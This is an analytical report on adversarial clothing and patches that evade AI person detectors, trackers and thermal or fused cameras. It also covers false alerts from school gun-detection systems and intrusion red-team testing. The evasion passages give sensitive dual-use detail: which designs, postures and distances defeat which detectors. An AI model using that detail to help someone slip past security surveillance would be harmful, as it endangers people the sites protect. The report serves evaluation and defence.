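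Such patterns may also become easier to obtain. Anyone with a printer can copy a pattern that took skill to compute, and several of these research groups have published their code. But defenders can photograph a widely copied pattern and retrain their detector on it. Computing a replacement then requires either access to the retrained detector or a pattern that transfers well to it from another model. The evidence so far suggests that printed patterns transfer poorly, so copied patterns look like a limited threat to a detector whose owner keeps it private and updates it. A public detector that a firm installs unchanged is more exposed, because anyone can compute a pattern against an exact copy.

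Armies have more reason than burglars to try such patterns. They may capture an opponent's drone and recover its detector, and they gain from small improvements. If a pattern lowers the detection rate from 90% to 80%, about 100 more trucks go undetected over 1,000 journeys, but a burglar who makes one attempt still faces an 80% chance of an alarm.

The US military has taken an interest in this research. The US Air Force's research office funded the work by Bagley and colleagues, and two researchers from the US Army's laboratory worked with Fang and colleagues. None of these studies and reviews describes a criminal or a soldier using a computed pattern to evade a detector. Bagley and colleagues write that patches have been "successfully weaponized" against person detectors, but the three works they cite are the experiments by Thys, Xu and Wu and their colleagues. The lack of known cases is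 only weak evidence that none exist, because a successful pattern raises no alarm, and anyone who later watched the recording would have to realise that the pattern on the shirt was meant to evade the detector.

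## Detection over many frames and with several sensors

Most success rates for computed patterns are per frame. A camera system that analyses five frames a second gets 100 pictures of someone who takes 20 seconds to reach the fence, and it doesn't need to detect the person in all of them. Many sites also have a thermal camera, which a printed pattern may not affect. The extra frames and the second camera help less if whatever causes one miss also causes the others.

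### Three detections in five frames

One simple rule raises an alarm when the detector finds a person in at least three of five successive frames. If it finds the person in each frame with probability p, and the frames are independent, the chance of an alarm is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five detections. At p = 0.9 they add up to 99.1%, and at p = 0.3 to only 16.3%. But 100 frames contain 20 separate windows of five. Even at p = 0.3, the chance that none of the 20 triggers the alarm is 0.837²⁰, or about 3%. On this calculation, a pattern that hides its wearer in 70% of frames still fails to prevent an alarm in 97% of approaches.

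The rule also reduces false alarms. If errors were independent, it would cut the 2,070 false alarms a day in the earlier example to about two, and the operator could then lower the threshold to catch more intruders. But a wall lamp that looks like a fire in one frame usually looks like one in the next, so the actual reduction is smaller.

### How a tracker links detections

When several people are in view, the system has to track them by working out which detections belong to the same person. *PapMOT* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps. The tracker keeps a path for each object and predicts where its box will be in the next frame. It then compares each prediction with each new box by IoU and pairs them so that the overlaps are as large as possible.

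If no box matches, the tracker can continue the path for a while using only predicted positions. Suppose a person moving 10 pixels per frame disappears behind a post for three frames. In the fourth frame, the tracker checks for a box 40 pixels beyond their last known position and resumes the path if it finds one.

ByteTrack, a widely used tracker, also uses low-scoring detections. With a threshold of 0.5, a box that scores 0.3 would normally be discarded, but ByteTrack can use it to extend a path if it lies where a person already being tracked is expected to be. This helps it follow people who pass behind a bush. It helps less against an intruder whose scores are low from the first frame, because a low-scoring box can't start a path.

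Trackers can also make an identity switch, giving a new number to a person they were already following. Suppose an alarm requires a single path of at least 50 frames. The detector finds an intruder in 120 consecutive frames, but the tracker changes the intruder's number after frames 40 and 80. It records three people with paths of 40 frames each, so no alarm sounds.

### Misses that come together

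The 97% figure assumes that frames are independent, but they are correlated when an intruder wears the same pattern or crawls throughout the approach. Suppose a pattern works well from the front and badly from the side. In a third of approaches, the camera sees the wearer from the side and detects them in 80% of frames. In the rest, it sees them from the front and detects them in 5%. The average is still 30% per frame, but the three-in-five rule now catches nearly everyone in the first group and only 2% of the second, or about 35% of intruders overall. An intruder who knows to face the camera therefore has about a 2% chance of being caught. Doubling the number of windows raises the overall rate only to 36%.

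Posture can also affect how often a detector finds a person. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) computed a clothing texture to evade a small YOLOv5 model and filmed people wearing it with a surveillance camera mounted three or five metres up. The detector found people in ordinary clothes in every posture. It found people wearing the texture in 36% of frames when they walked, 16% when they ran, 9% when they stood still and 7.5% when they sneaked.

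If frames within each posture were independent, the rule would catch a walking wearer in more than 99% of approaches and a sneaking one in about 7%. These figures are rough because they come from only ten videos. Huang and colleagues think that large limb movements disrupt the pattern and expose more of the body's normal appearance. This explanation fits the result for walking but not the lower detection rate for running.

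### Attacks measured on tracks

Huang and colleagues designed their search to produce one long run of missed frames rather than many short ones, by making the penalty for a new detection grow with the number of missed frames before it. They tested four trackers, apparently on simulated street scenes. In the table, "lost" is the attack's success rate against the tracker, which appears to be the share of frames without a correct track. Each pair of figures compares ordinary clothes with the computed texture.

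| Tracker | Lost | Longest loss, in frames | Identity switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSORT | 7.7% → 56.7% | 10 → 74 | 1.0 → 1.8 |
| ByteTrack | 8.5% → 89.5% | 8 → 47 | 1.0 → 2.1 |
| QDTrack | 14.6% → 29.2% | 13 → 13 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| SiamRPN++ | 4.6% → 6.2% | 6 → 8 | – |

The DeepSORT result shows how strongly misses can cluster. If each frame had an independent 57% chance of a loss, the chance of 20 losses in a row would be about 1 in 84,000, yet the longest run was 74 losses. DeepSORT lost the pedestrian for ten frames in a row even when the pedestrian wore ordinary clothes, so misses can cluster without an attack.

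The number of interruptions can be misleading, because one long gap in tracking helps an intruder more than many short ones. An earlier pattern by members of the same team broke DeepSORT's track 22 times on average, compared with five for the new one, but its longest loss was about half as long.

A system can still raise an alarm after losing a track. At 25 frames per second, the speed of the team's real camera, 74 frames last about three seconds. ByteTrack still had a correct track about 10% of the time, and if those frames were close together, a three-in-five rule could have raised an alarm. The results show that the texture would badly disrupt a system that follows people, but they don't measure how many complete approaches would raise no alarm.

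Of the two trackers that resisted best, QDTrack compares the appearance of objects between frames, which partly makes up for missed detections. The other, SiamRPN++, doesn't use a detector. It searches each frame for something resembling a given picture of the target, so it can follow an intruder only after a person or another system has found the intruder.

Huang and colleagues also tested Sparse4D-v3, a driving model that combines evidence over time and from several cameras. It missed 36% of targets without a pattern and 66% with the new texture. The team credits the texture's consistency over time, but the 2019 T-shirt pattern by Xu and colleagues, designed for single frames, led the model to miss 65% in the same test, so the special training seems to have added little here. The team says its texture may fail against systems that smooth their results heavily over time, and it did not test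 systems that look for suspicious gaps in a person's path.

Other attacks are meant to make the tracker confuse people's identities. *PapMOT* uses a printed patch that the detector mistakes for another person, and the tracker then gives the real person's identity to the false box. In digital tests with ByteTrack, it scored 79.5 out of 100 on the team's own measure of identity confusion, compared with 7.4 for the 2019 patch by Thys and colleagues. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025) describes an earlier method that makes a box drift against the person's real movement until the tracker loses the path.

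These attacks threaten systems that count people or follow a suspect. They are poorly suited to evading a fence alarm, because a patch that looks like an extra person gives the system more to detect. In physical trials, Long and colleagues showed identity switches in example videos, but the patches worked only between about 0.8 and 4.1 metres from the camera and generally only when turned no more than 15 degrees away from it.

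### What a thermal camera sees

A thermal camera records the heat radiation that surfaces give off, while an ordinary camera records reflected light. The colours printed on a shirt usually have about the same temperature and radiate about equally well, so the pattern mostly disappears in a thermal image. To affect a thermal detector, clothing has to change how warm different parts of its surface appear.

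Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, did this by fixing pieces of insulation inside a coat. Less body heat reaches the fabric over each piece, so it looks darker to a thermal camera. They used a computer to search for an arrangement of dark areas that lowered the detector's score. Volunteers wearing the coat then turned on the spot three, five or seven metres from the camera, and the team ran the images through a YOLOv9 detector that they had trained further on thermal images.

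| Clothing | Missed indoors | Missed outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.1% | 8.4% |
| Insulation placed at random | 26.5% | 23.0% |
| Insulation placed by computer | 80.1% | 76.9% |

How the insulation is arranged matters more than the insulation itself. Zhu and colleagues had found earlier that fully insulated clothing had little effect, perhaps because an evenly cool body keeps its outline. The fairly high confidence threshold of 0.7 also made the attack more likely to succeed.

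The coat also has physical limits. It hid people well up to eight metres away, but its effect dropped quickly beyond that. Above about 30°C, the insulated areas are almost as warm as the rest of the coat, so the pattern fades. Such hot weather also reduces the contrast between people and their surroundings. Crossing the arms covered part of the pattern and lowered the miss rate from 81% to 61%. Fog made little difference to the miss rate, which was 75% in fog and 78% in sunshine.

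The coat's effect carried over only partly to other detectors. It evaded YOLOv8 in 50% of physical tests and DINO, a detector of a different design, in 19%. A second coat, designed against three detectors at once, raised these figures to 68% and 57%. But both coats look ordinary in visible light, so a detector using a normal camera in daylight should detect the wearer about as well as it detects anyone else.

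### Three ways to combine two cameras

A printed pattern fails against a thermal camera, and an insulated coat fails against an ordinary one, so one defence is to install both cameras. How well this works depends on the rule for combining their detections. Suppose each camera independently misses 10% of people and raises false alarms on 2% of empty scenes. If either camera can trigger the alarm, misses fall to 1% and false alarms rise to about 4%. If both must detect someone, misses rise to 19% and false alarms fall to 0.04%.

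A fairer comparison sets the thresholds so that each arrangement has the same false alarm rate. In the earlier example, each camera's raw scores are around 2 for targets and −1 for background, with a standard deviation of 1. To keep false alarms at 2% under the either-camera rule, each camera can contribute only about 1%. That requires a threshold of 1.33, at which each camera misses 25% of people and the chance that both miss is 0.25², or 6%. Under the both-cameras rule, each camera can raise false alarms on 14% of scenes, because 0.14² is about 2%. The thresholds drop to 0.07, and each camera finds 97% of people.

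A third option is to train a single model on both images. Adding the two raw scores is a simple approximation of this. The last column of the table shows the results when a pattern lowers the wearer's average score on the visible camera to that of the background but leaves the thermal score unchanged.

| Arrangement, at 2% false alarms | Misses, ordinary clothes | Misses, pattern that works on the visible camera |
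|---|---|---|
| Visible camera alone | 17% | 98% |
| Alarm if either detects | 6% | 25% |
| Alarm only if both detect | 5% | 86% |
| Scores added together | 1.4% | 47% |

A buyer who tested only with people in ordinary clothes would choose the combined score and see almost no difference between the other two rules. That difference becomes large when an attacker defeats the visible camera. Defeating one camera is enough to evade the both-cameras rule, but under the either-camera rule the thermal camera still catches three quarters of intruders. The combined score falls in between because the low score from the visible camera cancels part of the evidence from the thermal one.

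A learned model might do better than simple addition, for example by relying less on the visible image at night. But normal training data contain nobody dressed to deceive one of the cameras, so training won't necessarily prepare the model for it. *Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2020), an early test with digitally altered images, found that a visible-thermal model was vulnerable even to attacks on only one of its two inputs.

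A camera failure has similar effects. The either-camera rule continues with the other camera, and the both-cameras rule never raises an alarm. Rathinam, Pauly and colleagues point out in *Hybrid Attention for Robust RGB-T Pedestrian Detection in Real-World Conditions* (2024) that existing learned models are designed for two fully overlapping images, although real cameras often share only part of their view. They propose a model that handles partial overlap and the loss of a sensor.

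### Clothing made for both cameras

An intruder can also try to defeat the visible and thermal cameras at once. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, made shirts and trousers that combine printed colours with areas of film that change the thermal image. The team tested 5,220 pairs of images of five volunteers wearing the clothes indoors and outdoors, from morning to nightfall, seen from all sides at 2 to 15 metres.

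They tested separate YOLO11 detectors for each camera and three kinds of combined model. Early fusion merges the images before detection, middle fusion merges the features that the network extracts from them, and late fusion merges the outputs of two detectors.

| Detector | Misses, ordinary clothes | Misses, computed clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 15.2% | 73.5% |
| Middle fusion | 19.6% | 76.5% |
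| Late fusion | 15.3% | 79.2% |
| Visible camera alone | 9.4% | 61.2% |
| Thermal camera alone | 11.6% | 64.4% |

The combined models did worse than either separate detector, even with ordinary clothes. The separate detectors were also newer, so this doesn't prove that combining images is harmful. The results show that a second sensor alone is not enough to counter clothing with a computed design. Random patterns of the same materials had almost no effect, so the computed design caused the misses.

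The separate detectors' miss rates can be used to estimate those of the other two rules. If the detectors' misses were independent, the either-camera rule would miss 0.612 × 0.644, or 39%, of people in the computed clothing, and the both-cameras rule would miss 86%. The either-camera rule's true miss rate could be anywhere from 26% to 61%, depending on how often both detectors fail on the same image pair. For people in ordinary clothes, the same calculation gives miss rates of 1% for the either-camera rule and 20% for the both-cameras rule.

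Even in the worst case, the either-camera rule would thus detect people in the computed clothing in 39% of frames. If the frames were independent, the three-in-five rule would almost certainly catch them during a 20-second approach, but many could get through if the misses cluster. The published rates pool frames from 116 videos, so they don't show how much the misses cluster. They also count badly placed boxes as misses.

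The attacker needs to know or guess how the system combines its cameras, but can prepare for several possibilities at once. In digital tests, clothing designed against one of the combined models evaded the separate YOLO11 detectors in at most 1% of cases. Clothing designed against all the arrangements worked on every one, and evaded four unfamiliar systems in 76% to 99% of cases. Keeping the combination rule secret gives limited protection against an attacker who prepares this way.

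Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest treating disagreement between visible and thermal cameras as a warning sign, which could expose clothing that hides the wearer from only one of them. But if the cameras have the miss rates above and their errors are independent, they would disagree about 19% of people in ordinary clothes. Raising an alarm for every disagreement would have the same effect as the either-camera rule, including all its false alarms. The signal is more useful if the system sends these cases to a guard to check.

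Both cameras can also fail without any computed pattern. On a warm, dark night, a person may be hard to see in both images. A cardboard box like the Marines' would hide the body from an ordinary camera and, until the cardboard warmed up, hide much of the body's heat from a thermal one. In that case, more cameras of either kind would help less than a simple motion alarm.

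## Gun detection in schools: misses, false alarms and human review

American schools use learned detectors to search camera footage for guns, which are much smaller than people and very rarely appear. Two of the main suppliers are Omnilert and ZeroEyes. Omnilert says its software runs in more than 600 schools. Both companies have people check the detector's findings before anyone calls the police, so the results depend on the reviewers as well as the model.

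### From a camera frame to a police call

Omnilert's Gun Detect software runs on a school's existing cameras. Detections above a set threshold go to Omnilert's own monitoring staff, who pass the convincing ones to the school (Matthews, *What is Omnilalert?*, 2026). In Baltimore County, Maryland, the district's safety staff then validate or cancel each alert. They notify the police only if they validate it (Baltimore County Public Schools, *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update*, 2025).

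ZeroEyes trained its detector on images of more than 100 types of firearm and sends the detector's findings to its own analysts, according to Jacobs in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*. The company told Undark, for *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, that the analysts' screens stay blank until the software finds a gun, so the analysts cannot catch guns the software misses.

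None of these cameras can see a pistol inside a backpack or under a jacket. The chance of a warning is a product of three factors:

P(warning) = P(gun in view of a monitored camera) × P(detector finds it) × P(reviewers pass it on)

If the three values are 30%, 90% and 95%, the school gets a warning in 26% of cases. Improving the detector from 90% to 99% raises this to only 28%, while doubling the chance that a camera captures the gun, from 30% to 60%, raises it to 51%. A detection rate measured on pictures of guns gives only the second value.

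### The shooting at Antioch High School

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He fired ten shots in 17 seconds, killed a 16-year-old student, wounded another and then killed himself. The school's Omnilert system was running but did not detect his pistol.

Omnilert describes this as a failure of coverage, meaning that no monitored camera captured the gun, rather than a failure to recognize a gun in the picture. Its chief executive told NBC News, in remarks that Futurism repeats, that the weapon was not visible and that this was "not a case of the firearm not being recognized". The company made a narrower claim to Undark, that nobody had brandished the weapon in view of "cameras running visual gun detection". This leaves open whether a camera without the software captured it. Omnilert has since advised schools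 to switch detection on for all eligible cameras, which would help only when a gun is in view of a camera that would otherwise not be running the software.

In May 2026, a student whose arm was grazed by a bullet sued Omnilert and the firm that installed the system. His complaint alleges that Omnilert knew or should have known about significant limitations that could cause the system to miss a gun in a real emergency. According to Matthews, the complaint names camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of the weapon. Placement and visibility mainly affect whether a camera captures the gun, while poor light and distance can make a detector miss a gun that is in the picture. No court has ruled on the claims. The recordings could settle much of the dispute, because a clear image of the pistol from a monitored camera would contradict Omnilert's account.

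That point is only part of the lawsuit's case, which also quotes Omnilert's marketing promises of "unparalleled reliability" and detection "before a shot is fired". Even a perfect detector cannot detect a gun before the first shot if the attacker hides it until he fires. An alert at the first shot might have brought help sooner, but reviewers would have had to confirm it within seconds for it to make any difference while he was firing.

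### A bag of crisps at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County after football practice. He had been eating Doritos, a brand of crisps. The school district gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7.04 pm | Omnilert sends an alert |
| 7.05–7.06 pm | Two district safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
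| 7.17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7.23 pm | The first officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon |

Omnilert's monitoring team had reviewed the image and verified it as a likely gun before the alert went out, a company spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner (*Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*). Police pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him, searched him and found an empty chip bag.

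Maryland's inspector general for education investigated the incident and reported in November 2025. According to The Baltimore Banner, the report found that the position and angle of Allen's hand triggered the alert. He was holding something near his hip that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. Omnilert also blamed the lighting and the colours of the bag. The explanations are compatible, because people hold guns in characteristic ways, and a detector trained on pictures of them may learn the hand's position as a cue. Allen, who saw the image, said it looked nothing like a gun.

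The inspector general also examined why the cancellation did not stop the police. Omnilert had notified 15 people, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the picture on a phone. Viewing an alert this way could cause a user to miss the cancellation message. The principal reported noticing the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds.

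Four students sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers in November 2026, and their complaint goes further than the inspector general's findings. It alleges that the software assigned the detection 90% confidence, and that the principal sent the school's police officer a screenshot more than ten minutes after the cancellation (IBTimes UK, *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*). It also alleges that officers handcuffed and searched all four students (Simpson, 2026, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*), and that the officers had the picture but did not review it before drawing their guns (WMAR-2 News, *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*). No court has tested these claims yet.

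The students' lawyer says the principal overrode the cancellation, but the inspector general found that the principal had not seen it. The difference affects the remedy, because a clearer notice would help someone who missed the cancellation but not someone who read it and called the police anyway.

The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train them twice a year. Investigators could not confirm that the original in-person training took place because the district provided no attendance records. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* also reports a finding that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved.

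The investigation found no racial bias in the software, a finding Allen's grandfather disputes. The stated reason is that the software analyzes moving objects and does not use race. That describes the intended design, but a detector that doesn't use race as an input can still make more errors for one group, for example if dark objects are harder to distinguish against dark skin. Testing for this would require comparing false-alert rates between groups under similar conditions.

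### Why almost every alert is false

A detector can make very few errors per camera and still produce almost nothing but false alerts. Baltimore County planned to run Omnilert on 7,000 cameras, as Campus Security Today's *Maryland School District to Deploy Omnilert AI Active Shooter Solution* (2023) reported. (The inspector general later counted 9,500.) Suppose that each of 7,000 cameras produces one false alert every 1,000 school days. If the software checks one frame a second for eight hours a day, that is one false alert in 28.8 million frames. Over a school year of 180 days, the district gets

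7,000 × 180 / 1,000 = 1,260 false alerts

Suppose also that two guns a year appear in view of a camera and that the detector finds 90% of them, or 1.8 on average. The share of alerts that are real is

1.8 / (1.8 + 1,260) = 0.14%

or about one in 700. A detector that found every visible gun would raise this only to 0.16%. Halving the false alerts would double it to about 0.29%. For half of all alerts to be real, each camera could produce only one false alert in 700,000 school days, or nearly 3,900 school years. Raising the alarm threshold that far would probably also lose some of the guns.

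The assumed rate works out to seven alerts a day. The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that Baltimore County gets 12 false positives a day, a figure from one side in a lawsuit. The inspector general found that the district's staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1% required a call to the police.

The students' complaint presents this as a false-positive rate of more than 99%, but Matthews points out that the two are not the same. Some alerts showed replica guns or other objects that deserved a closer look. Most people would want the software to flag a realistic toy gun, even when no police response is needed.

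These figures also suggest that the alleged 90% confidence did not mean a 90% chance of a real gun. A confidence score can be far too high when real targets are rarer than in the training data.

### What reviewers add and how they fail

Most false detections never reach a school. According to Matthews, the inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged. Out of 10,000 flagged objects, 400 would go to the district, and fewer than four would lead to a call to the police.

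Review can therefore greatly reduce the number of false alerts in the example above. The next table shows the results if the 1,260 false alerts are the detector's raw output, the company's reviewers reject 96% of them, and each round of review forwards 95% of the alerts for real guns.

| Stage | False alerts a year | Real guns a year | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 1,260 | 1.8 | 0.14% |
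| After the company's reviewers | 50 | 1.7 | 3.3% |
| After district staff who reject 98% of the remaining false alerts | 1 | 1.6 | 62% |
| After district staff who reject only 80% | 10 | 1.6 | 14% |

Two rounds of review cut the false alerts from 1,260 to between one and ten. They also cut the share of visible guns that lead to a police call from 90% to 81%, because each round rejects a few alerts about real guns.

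The 80% in the last row may be more realistic than the 98%, because the first reviewers remove the obvious mistakes and leave the images that look most like guns. At Kenwood, Omnilert's staff made the same mistake as the detector, and a company spokesperson said the image still looked like a gun to most people even after they knew it wasn't one. The district's reviewers recognised the mistake within two minutes, so a second round of review can catch what the first missed.

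At Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, ZeroEyes flagged a student carrying a clarinet. Its analysts apparently did not stop the alert, and the school went into a "code red" lockdown as police responded. The principal later asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon. This suggests that the student was holding the clarinet like a gun, and that pose may have misled both the software and the people reviewing its alert.

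Reviewers also have reasons to forward doubtful images. Omnilert says that it sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people "because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". That rule is sensible for the company's reviewers if somebody else makes the final decision carefully. District staff, however, may be tempted to cancel alerts without looking. If fewer than 1% of their alerts need the police, someone who cancelled every one would be right more than 99% of the time. Sandia's "cry wolf" effect would make this carelessness more likely over the years.

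At Kenwood, the reviewers reached the right answer but the police came anyway, a failure that no improvement in judging images can prevent. Suppose a district correctly cancels 1,000 false alerts a year but also sends each one to ten other people. If each of them overlooks the cancellation and calls the police once in 10,000 alerts, officers will respond to a cancelled alert about once a year. Sending the alerts to two other people instead of ten would reduce this to about once in five years. The inspector general's advice to review the number of recipients addresses this risk.

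In November 2025, after the incident at Kenwood, another Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School in the same county, according to Hoodline's *False Alarm at Parkville High School Questions AI Security in Baltimore County* (2025), which relies on a local television report. Officers searched the school and found no weapon.

### Scanners for hidden weapons

The main limit of cameras is that they cannot see a weapon inside a bag. Some schools use entrance sensors that can respond to one, but these sensors have to distinguish weapons from everything else students carry.

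Evolv's scanners are the best-documented example. One reportedly missed the knife used in a 2022 school stabbing in Utica, New York. The FTC accused the company of deceptively advertising that its scanners could reliably detect weapons. The November 2024 settlement bars Evolv from making unsupported claims and requires it to let schools cancel their contracts. The case did not establish a detection rate, because it concerned what Evolv could prove. Undark reports that the scanners have also found weapons, including a loaded gun in a student's backpack, but the Utica district replaced its high school's scanners with traditional metal detectors.

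New York City tried Evolv scanners at subway stations for a month in 2024. By the police department's count, 2,749 scans produced 118 false alarms and found 12 knives and no guns. The false alarm rate was only 4.3%, but there were still about ten false alarms for every knife found. The trial could not show how many weapons the scanners missed, because the police did not search everyone who passed through without an alarm.

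Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tested a weapons detector that uses Wi-Fi signals. Small sensors near the entrances measured how people and their belongings changed the radio waves around them, and a learned model looked for patterns associated with weapons. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that the system often mistook binders, metal water bottles and battery packs for weapons. The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, but the superintendent said the system was "not near" that and switched it off. The district will get its money back. The system's maker, CurvePoint, replied that Hempfield was a test site and not an operational deployment, and blamed "environmental challenges".

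Even 95% accuracy might not have been enough. If it meant that the system wrongly flagged 5% of unarmed students, a school of 1,000 would get about 50 false alarms every morning. A system that never raised an alarm would be more than 99% accurate on almost any day, because hardly any students carry a weapon.

### The evidence for camera systems

Little independent evidence shows how well the camera systems work in schools. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University who co-wrote a 2024 paper on the limits of visual weapons detection, told Undark that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint. But he said "we don't know yet how successful or valid" they are in the real world. According to his paper, there is little or no empirical evidence of such systems preventing a shooting in a setting like a school. Jacobs reports that few independent evaluations of ZeroEyes exist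 and that the company has published little about its accuracy or false alerts.

The inspector general's figures are the most useful outside information about daily operation, but they cover only alerts, so they cannot be used to calculate a detection rate. That requires staged tests with known weapons.

The companies and their customers do report successes. ZeroEyes says it has identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns, although it did not tell Undark how many were real or how many it had missed. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) mentions a district where an AI system identified six real firearms. In Baltimore County, Councilman Julian Jones, who had demanded a review after Kenwood, said officials showed him cases where Omnilert "captured valuable information that helped prevent bad outcomes". If such cases hold up, they are a benefit that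 counts of false alerts leave out. Seminole County, the district with the clarinet alarm, pays $250,000 for ZeroEyes and would not say whether it had ever stopped a threat.

The strongest argument for these systems is that a rare success could be very valuable and the price is modest. Matthews puts Baltimore County's spending on Omnilert's monitoring at $560,000 a year, or about $5.09 per student. The software uses the schools' existing cameras, needs no queue at the entrance, and can monitor car parks and playing fields that a metal detector at the door does not cover. It could give early warning of someone openly carrying a rifle towards a school. The district also presents it as one layer of security alongside entrance scanners and school police officers, and in that role it can be useful without catching every gun.

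The price per student doesn't account for false alerts, which can lead to armed searches and lockdowns. The value of a correct alert also depends on how much time it saves. David Riedman, who runs a database of American school shootings, said he had never seen one "where there was a lack of notification", and suggested that the money could have paid for a counsellor. His objection is strongest for attacks like the one at Antioch, where the gunman fired all his shots within seconds. It is weaker when the gun is visible for several minutes before the first shot, but nobody has published a count of how often that happens in view of a monitored camera.

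## Testing with live intruders and red teams

To measure a detection rate, testers have to stage intrusions, record when each one happened and check whether the alarm sounded. Security engineers did this at military and nuclear sites long before cameras used learned detectors. For example, Blount, Malone and Miller (1991) reported on such tests for the US Army in *Operational Performance Testing of Fence-Mounted Perimeter Intrusion Detection Systems*.

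### Varying how the intruder moves

With older sensors, engineers had a physical reason to vary how their test intruders moved. A light beam at waist height, for example, misses anyone who crawls under it. *Gathering Performance Data*, a set of US training slides, tells testers to consider intruders who run, walk, crawl, drive, cut or blast their way in, or show false credentials. It also says that a sensor's performance depends on the intruder's size, speed, tools and knowledge. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on the perimeter sensors its staff accept reflects the same concern in the five movements of its design goal.

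The US Department of Energy's *Physical Security Systems Assessment Guide* (2016) says a test should ideally push a system to the limits of the threat its site has to withstand, under realistic conditions. It divides an opponent's methods into force, stealth and deceit. Someone who uses force expects to set off the alarm and comes ready to fight. Stealth means avoiding or disabling the sensors, and deceit means going through a check normally, for example with a fake badge. The Marines under the cardboard box combined stealth and deceit, since they moved in full view and relied on looking like something else.

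According to the guide, realistic tests take more labour and time than any other check and can create safety risks, and guards who know about an assessment tend to be more alert than usual. Some tests work only if the guards don't know about them.

The guide lets assessors save effort by testing a sample of doors with identical alarms. This is riskier with learned detectors, because two identical cameras facing different backgrounds can perform very differently. Learned detectors also need to be retested as conditions change. *Performance Testing of Interior Detection Systems*, a set of workshop slides on indoor sensors, suggests testing their effectiveness every six months, every year or as the site requires, and includes a check on where the furniture stands. For a fence camera, the equivalent would be retesting after a change of season, lens or software.

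### The Home Office's library of intruders

Recorded video avoids some of these problems because every system faces the same intruders. The UK Home Office's *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems* (2011) is the user guide to i-LIDS, a collection of test video that the British government launched in 2006. One of its scenarios, the "sterile zone", shows the ground between two security fences, where nobody should be, and a system must raise an alarm whenever a person enters that area.

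Actors approached the fence alone or in pairs, either head-on or diagonally. They used nine kinds of movement: walking, walking with a ladder, running, creeping, walking in a crouch, running in a crouch, crawling, dragging the body along the ground and rolling like a log. Two cameras filmed the site between dawn and night, in weather that included rain, snow and fog. The footage also contains common causes of false alarms, such as foxes, rabbits, bats, insects on the lens, flickering lights and a camera switching from colour to monochrome.

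The library has three equivalent sets of video, each about 24 hours long. Developers could train their systems on the first and test them on the second, but the Home Office kept the third private. Manufacturers that reported a high enough score on the second set could submit their systems for an official trial. Officials then played the private footage into each system and compared its alarms with a log of the real intrusions. Systems that passed went into a catalogue for government buyers and operators of critical infrastructure. The Home Office did not publish the pass marks, so buyers did not know what score a listed system had needed to pass.

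An alarm counted as a detection if it came within ten seconds of the start of an intrusion. The official score combined the detection rate r with p, the share of alarms that were real:

F1 = (α + 1) × r × p / (r + α × p)

α sets how much detection matters compared with false alarms. For systems that alert a guard in real time, the Home Office set α at 0.65, which gives more weight to avoiding false alarms. For systems that only mark recordings for later review, it set α at 75, which gives almost all the weight to detection.

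Suppose a test has 100 intrusions, ten of them by people crawling. System A detects all 100 and raises ten false alarms. System B misses every crawler and raises no false alarms. B scores higher as a live alarm (0.958 to 0.943), but A scores higher for marking recordings (0.999 to 0.901). The live-alarm ranking may suit a site where guards would soon ignore a noisy alarm, but a buyer who sees only the score doesn't learn that any intruder could evade B by crawling.

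The score can also make false alarms look rarer than they would be in use, because p depends on how often intrusions happen. One of the two camera views in the public test set has 113 intrusions in about ten and a half hours of video. If a system detected them all and raised ten false alarms, 92% of its alarms would be real. But it would be raising about 23 false alarms a day, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's design goal is no more than two. At a fence with one intrusion a year, practically every alarm would be false. An ordinary site would probably have fewer than 23 false alarms a day, since the footage contains an unusual number of distractions.

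### Crawlers who stand up

The ten-second limit can hide a failure to detect crawling. In *Perimeter Intrusion Detection by Video Surveillance*, Lohani, Crispim-Junior and colleagues (2022) ran two systems on the public i-LIDS test video and scored them with limits of one, two and ten seconds. One system used YOLOv2, trained on a public photo collection that, according to the team, shows only standing people. It detected many more intruders within ten seconds than within one or two. When the team watched the intrusions it had missed at first, they found people crawling, rolling and dragging themselves along. The system detected them only once they stood up.

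Under the official rule, an intruder who crawls for eight seconds and then stands counts as a successful detection of a crawler, while one who stays down does not. A tester can separate the two cases by scoring the time before the intruder stands up. The distance an intruder can cover within the ten-second limit also depends on how they move. Someone running at five metres a second covers 50 metres and may already be over the fence, while someone crawling at 30 centimetres a second has moved three metres.

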